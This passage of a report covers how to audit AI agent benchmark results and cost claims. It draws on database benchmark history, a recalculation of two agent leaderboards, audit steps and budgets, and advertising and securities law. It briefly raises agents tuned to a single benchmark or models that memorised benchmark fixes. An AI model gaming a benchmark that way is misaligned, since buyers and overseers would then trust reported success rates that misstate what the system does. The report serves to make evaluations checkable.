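*Every Eval Ever* is a shared file format and public database for test results (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). In version 0.2.2, which the paper describes, each record must state who supplied the result, the model, the testing software and the scores. Token counts and running times are optional. The format has no main field for monetary cost, although the database can store costs that leaderboards publish. Contributors often leave optional fields empty, and about 99% of the runs in the database do not identify the service that ran the model. *Evaluation Cards*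 (2026) reuses the same fields.

Checklists have similar gaps. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether the tasks are valid, whether the grader is right and how the publisher reports the results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies this checklist to its own benchmark and finds that the main gap is the lack of a human baseline. The minimal evaluation package in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) includes exact versions, full logs, failure categories, statistics and test conditions, but not cost.

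*CRM-Agent-Bench* is a good model for the invalid-run field. It counts an agent's timeouts and calls to invented tools as failures, excludes runs with faults in the testing equipment, and reports that it excluded none. Its price figures are less useful to buyers because it ignores caching and prices every input token at the full rate. The $191.00 it lists for Claude Opus 5 could therefore be far above a customer's bill.

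Government guidance is voluntary and still at an early stage. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that reliability, not just accuracy, should be a goal of testing. In July, NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued its own guidance. It places agent evaluations out of scope but notes that many of its practices also apply to them (NAAIMES, 2026).

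The health-economics checklist described earlier is still a better model for cost accounts than any of these formats, because it covers whose costs count and over what period.

### The database benchmarks

Computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s. They advertised speeds on DebitCredit, a simulated bank workload that the computer scientist Jim Gray and colleagues published in 1985. But they ran it in different ways, and some left out expensive parts such as the network of terminals. In 1988, eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to set common rules.

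The main figures in a result on TPC-C, the Council's best-known test of order processing, are the number of new orders the system handles per minute, the system's price divided by that number, and the date from which customers can buy it. The price covers hardware, software and three years of maintenance. In 2010, Oracle reported 30,249,688 orders per minute and a price of $1.01 for each order per minute, so the whole system cost about $30.5 million.

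The vendor also has to publish a full disclosure report with an itemised price list and enough detail for a customer to repeat the test. A Council-certified auditor checks the result before publication, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge it. A vendor who advertises the speed must also give the price and availability date.

| Database rule | Equivalent for agents | Does it carry over? |
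|---|---|---|
| Price appears beside speed | Full cost appears beside the success rate | Yes |
| Customers can buy the tested system | Customers get the tested model and scaffold | Yes, until the provider withdraws the model |
| Full disclosure report | The one-page form, with logs | Partly, because logs may contain private data |
| Certified auditor | Auditor with access to logs, bills and reviewers | Partly, because acceptance is a matter of judgement |
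| Three-year price | Price on a stated date | Poorly, because models and token prices change within months |

The Council's price leaves out the cost of the people who operate the database. That omission would be much more serious for agents, because briefing and review make up $25,000 of the $36,500 in the worked account, or 68%.

#### How vendors gamed or left the tests

In 1993, the consultancy Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its score on the TPC-A benchmark. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules. The Council then banned such "benchmark specials". A few years later, vendors began calculating summaries in advance for TPC-D, a test of data analysis, which made some queries almost instantaneous. The Council replaced TPC-D in 1999.

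A company could test an agent using a scaffold that it tuned for one benchmark and never sells, or the model could have memorised the benchmark's fixes during training. A disclosure form can't prevent either problem, but an auditor can use it to compare the scaffold version with the product and the task dates with the model's training data.

The Council could punish misleading advertising, though only lightly. In 2009, Oracle advertised that it was faster than IBM on TPC-C before it had an audited result. The Council fined Oracle $10,000 and had it withdraw the advertisement.

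Vendors could also choose not to submit results. Almost all results on TPC-E, which the Council introduced in 2007 as a more modern test than TPC-C, came from systems running Microsoft's database. In 2021, the data company Databricks published an audited result on another benchmark and claimed to beat its rival Snowflake, which had not submitted a result. Snowflake disputed the comparison and said it did not want to take part in benchmarking wars. Some database licences prohibited customers from publishing their own test results.

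Audited tests were also expensive to run. The Council later introduced simpler "express" benchmarks, for which other members can review a result in place of a hired auditor. This kind of peer review might suit small teams that test agents.

#### Power measurements and cloud bills

MLPerf Power, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a narrower precedent. It measures a machine's electricity use during the speed test, so a vendor can't combine the speed of one setup with the power use of another. Likewise, a full-cost claim should take its successes, tokens and human minutes from the same batch of tasks.

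FOCUS, the FinOps Foundation's common format for cloud bills, could make token costs easier to check. It has separate columns for the list price, the contract price and the amount billed. Since version 1.2, released in May 2025, it has supported billing units such as tokens and credits. If a team tags each charge with an attempt number, an auditor can trace the charge to its run. The auditor would still need another record for the time spent by the team's own reviewers.

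### An outside audit of two leaderboards

Outsiders can find errors in agent benchmark results without access to a company. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results from the files that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench had already published, without running an agent. Liu found four kinds of error, all of which produced believable numbers.

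The Holistic Agent Leaderboard counted some model calls twice. The listed cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One row listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. The comparison of two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web described earlier, which Liu did not check, may have the same error. Its reported costs were $1,577 and $171, a ninefold difference. The true difference would be less than fivefold if the leaderboard doubled only the larger figure, and about eighteenfold if it doubled only the smaller one.

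A second error made one scaffold look worse than it was. In an airline customer-service test, the grader ran only when a conversation ended in a certain way. It graded 98% of attempts with a scaffold written for the test but only 51% with a general-purpose scaffold, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded those attempts on the 41 tasks that use the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap.

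The grader's actions also appeared in 68% of the 2,334 airline records as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls. Anyone searching the records for side effects could have blamed the agent for the grader's changes.

The fourth error came from regrading old τ²-bench runs with newer software. The software failed to recognise a setting in four files and replayed the runs without some of the tools they needed. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

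The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team confirmed its three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but had not recalculated the costs by 3 November 2026. Liu recommends safeguards such as publishing the share of attempts that reached the grader, labelling who took each recorded action, and naming the version of the grading software. The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. The published files also contain no invoices or records of human time.

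### Six audit steps

An auditor who works with the company can check the whole form:

1. Compare the logs with the invoices. Add up the cost of every logged call and compare the total with the provider's bill for the same account and dates. Check whether nested log entries count the same call twice.
2. Search for missing runs. Look for gaps in the attempt numbers, charges on other accounts, and tasks that arrived during the test period but are not in the sample.
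3. Rerun a random sample. The auditor, rather than the company, should choose the tasks and use the versions, settings and caps stated on the form.
4. Replay the changes. Apply the agent's logged writes to a copy of the starting state, compare the result with the recorded final state, and check both against the permission list. Keep the grader's actions in a separate log.
5. Review the accepted work again. Give it to reviewers who don't know the first decision or whether an agent or a person did the work. Mix in human work and some declined work.
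6. Interview the reviewers. Go through a few recent tasks with each of them, using their calendar and messages, and ask who else helped.

The first two steps work best together. The logs of the agent on the form account for $6,048, including the invalid runs. If the invoice is for $7,500, the remaining $1,452 is enough for another 726 attempts at the average price. That money may have paid for harmless setup trials, which belong under fixed costs, or for a bad batch that somebody discarded, in which case the claimed success rate is too high.

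A small rerun can expose only large errors. If the agent really solves 60% of bugs, a random sample of 50 will usually contain between 23 and 37 successes. A result of 15 would cast serious doubt on the claim, but 27 would not. An auditor can learn more by comparing the old and new results task by task. If the agent used to solve a bug in every run and now fails in every run, its model or scaffold has probably changed.

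Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a model for the blind review in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, because the grader had rejected valid work or the task was impossible. Two groups of people labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing each other's labels or those of two AI judges. The study did not include passes, so it can't show how many of those were wrong. An auditor who rechecks only accepted work would miss the errors that make an agent look worse than it is.

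Interviews can uncover larger costs than the other steps. Suppose reviewers spend another ten minutes discussing each output with colleagues, and nobody logs that time. For 600 outputs, this adds $6,000, as much as the agent's attempts cost. The cost per lasting repair rises from $128 to $149, and the saving falls from 13% to 9%. The auditor has to look for unlogged time in the human baseline too. Questions about specific tasks are safer than questions about overall savings, which developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged badly.

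#### Three records for each run

In their power-electronics study, Li, Gunawardena and Li show how to collect evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. For every run, they kept three records: the agent software's log of what the model proposed, the tools' record of what they carried out, and a separate calculation of the result. Comparing the first two could reveal an action that never took place. The third could show that the agent carried out its plan but still got the wrong result.

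The separate calculation has to start from the full data. In one case, a summary of certain frequencies suggested that a circuit's distortion was a few percent, but the full recording showed about 41%. The researchers also tested their checking program on submissions already known to be right or wrong. They also found faults in their own tasks from the records, so such an audit can protect an agent from being failed unfairly.

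The three records still omit the largest cost, which Li, Gunawardena and Li identify as labour that no meter records, such as writing the checks and keeping the runs separate.

### Who pays, and what stays private

An audit can cost more than it is worth to one customer. In an invented budget for auditing the agent on the form, the auditor charges $150 an hour and the company's reviewers cost $60 an hour.

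| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compare logs with invoices and search for missing runs, 14 hours | $2,100 |
| Rerun 50 bugs, with three attempts each | $300 |
| Replay 100 runs, 10 hours | $1,500 |
| Review 60 agent repairs and 30 human ones, 25 minutes each | $2,250 |
| Interview eight reviewers for an hour each | $1,680 |
| **Total** | **$7,830** |

The audit would cost about $7,800, a third of the $23,375 the team saved by using the agent. A single team would do better to check only the invoices and a few accepted repairs. For a seller with 100 similar customers, the same audit would cost $78 per customer, but each customer would still have to measure its own review time.

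Reruns are the cheapest item here because each attempt costs $2, but they can be the largest item in other evaluations. Hugging Face estimates that repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to more than $75,000. It also says that academic groups and journalists often run out of money before they encounter technical problems, which leaves much of the testing to the companies that build the models.

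Saved evidence can replace some of these reruns. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers register a test in advance and seal the grader. Outsiders can later replay the recorded decisions without paying to run a model. In one trial, collecting the evidence took 419 sessions and cost $54.27. A replay can expose a grading error, but it can't show how often the agent would succeed in new attempts.

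A seller who hires the auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The database council had this problem because vendors paid for their own audits, but it certified the auditors and let competitors challenge the results. An agent benchmark could go further by assigning auditors at random, setting the fee in advance and publishing every completed audit, including unfavourable ones. Buyers could also share the cost and choose the auditor themselves.

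Logs often contain source code, customers' messages and negotiated prices, so a company may reasonably refuse to publish them. The auditor can inspect them on the company's premises and publish only the counts, the sampling method and any unexplained differences. The auditor should also report which records they did not see and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that AI companies' own reports often mention outside assessors but give little detail about their methods. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether the assessor checked any invoices.

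### What the law covers

US law requires evidence for factual advertising claims, though it does not require a full-cost account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the advertisement mentions a certain level of proof, such as a test, the company must have that proof.

The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

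A claim that the bug-fixing agent is "45 times cheaper than an engineer" would need similar support. Even if its two prices, $3.33 and $150, are accurate, the advertisement could mislead buyers, because the agent's $3.33 leaves out review and the engineer's $150 is for finished work. The rule does not specify a cost boundary or a follow-up period, or require an outside audit. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. These rules mostly don't apply to a university that publishes a leaderboard and sells nothing, but they do apply to a vendor who quotes the leaderboard in an advertisement.

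Securities law covers statements to investors, as in the criminal case against Nate's founder. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice agent for drive-through orders. Presto had said the product eliminated human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help. Investors would have seen this if Presto had reported the minutes of human time per order.

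#### The White House accord

The auditors that large AI companies have promised to hire will probably not check full-cost claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the deadline for both is 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

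The reported terms concern safety and internal controls and do not mention success rates, prices or savings. An auditor of internal controls might check whether a company's logs are complete, which would make a later cost audit easier, but the auditor would have no obvious reason to ask customers how long they spend on review. The standards due in January could still expand the scope of the audits.

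Other federal programmes leave the same gap. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not disclose the metrics. NIST's new testing programme does measure performance, but Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety.

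For now, buyers can get more through their contracts. A customer of the bug-fixing agent could require the completed form, the right to have an auditor inspect the logs, and a refund if the first 1,000 bugs cost more than $142 per lasting repair, the upper end of the seller's interval. Both sides would first have to agree on who decides whether a repair is acceptable and how to record the customer's time, because the customer would otherwise have a reason to reject good work or overstate its hours.
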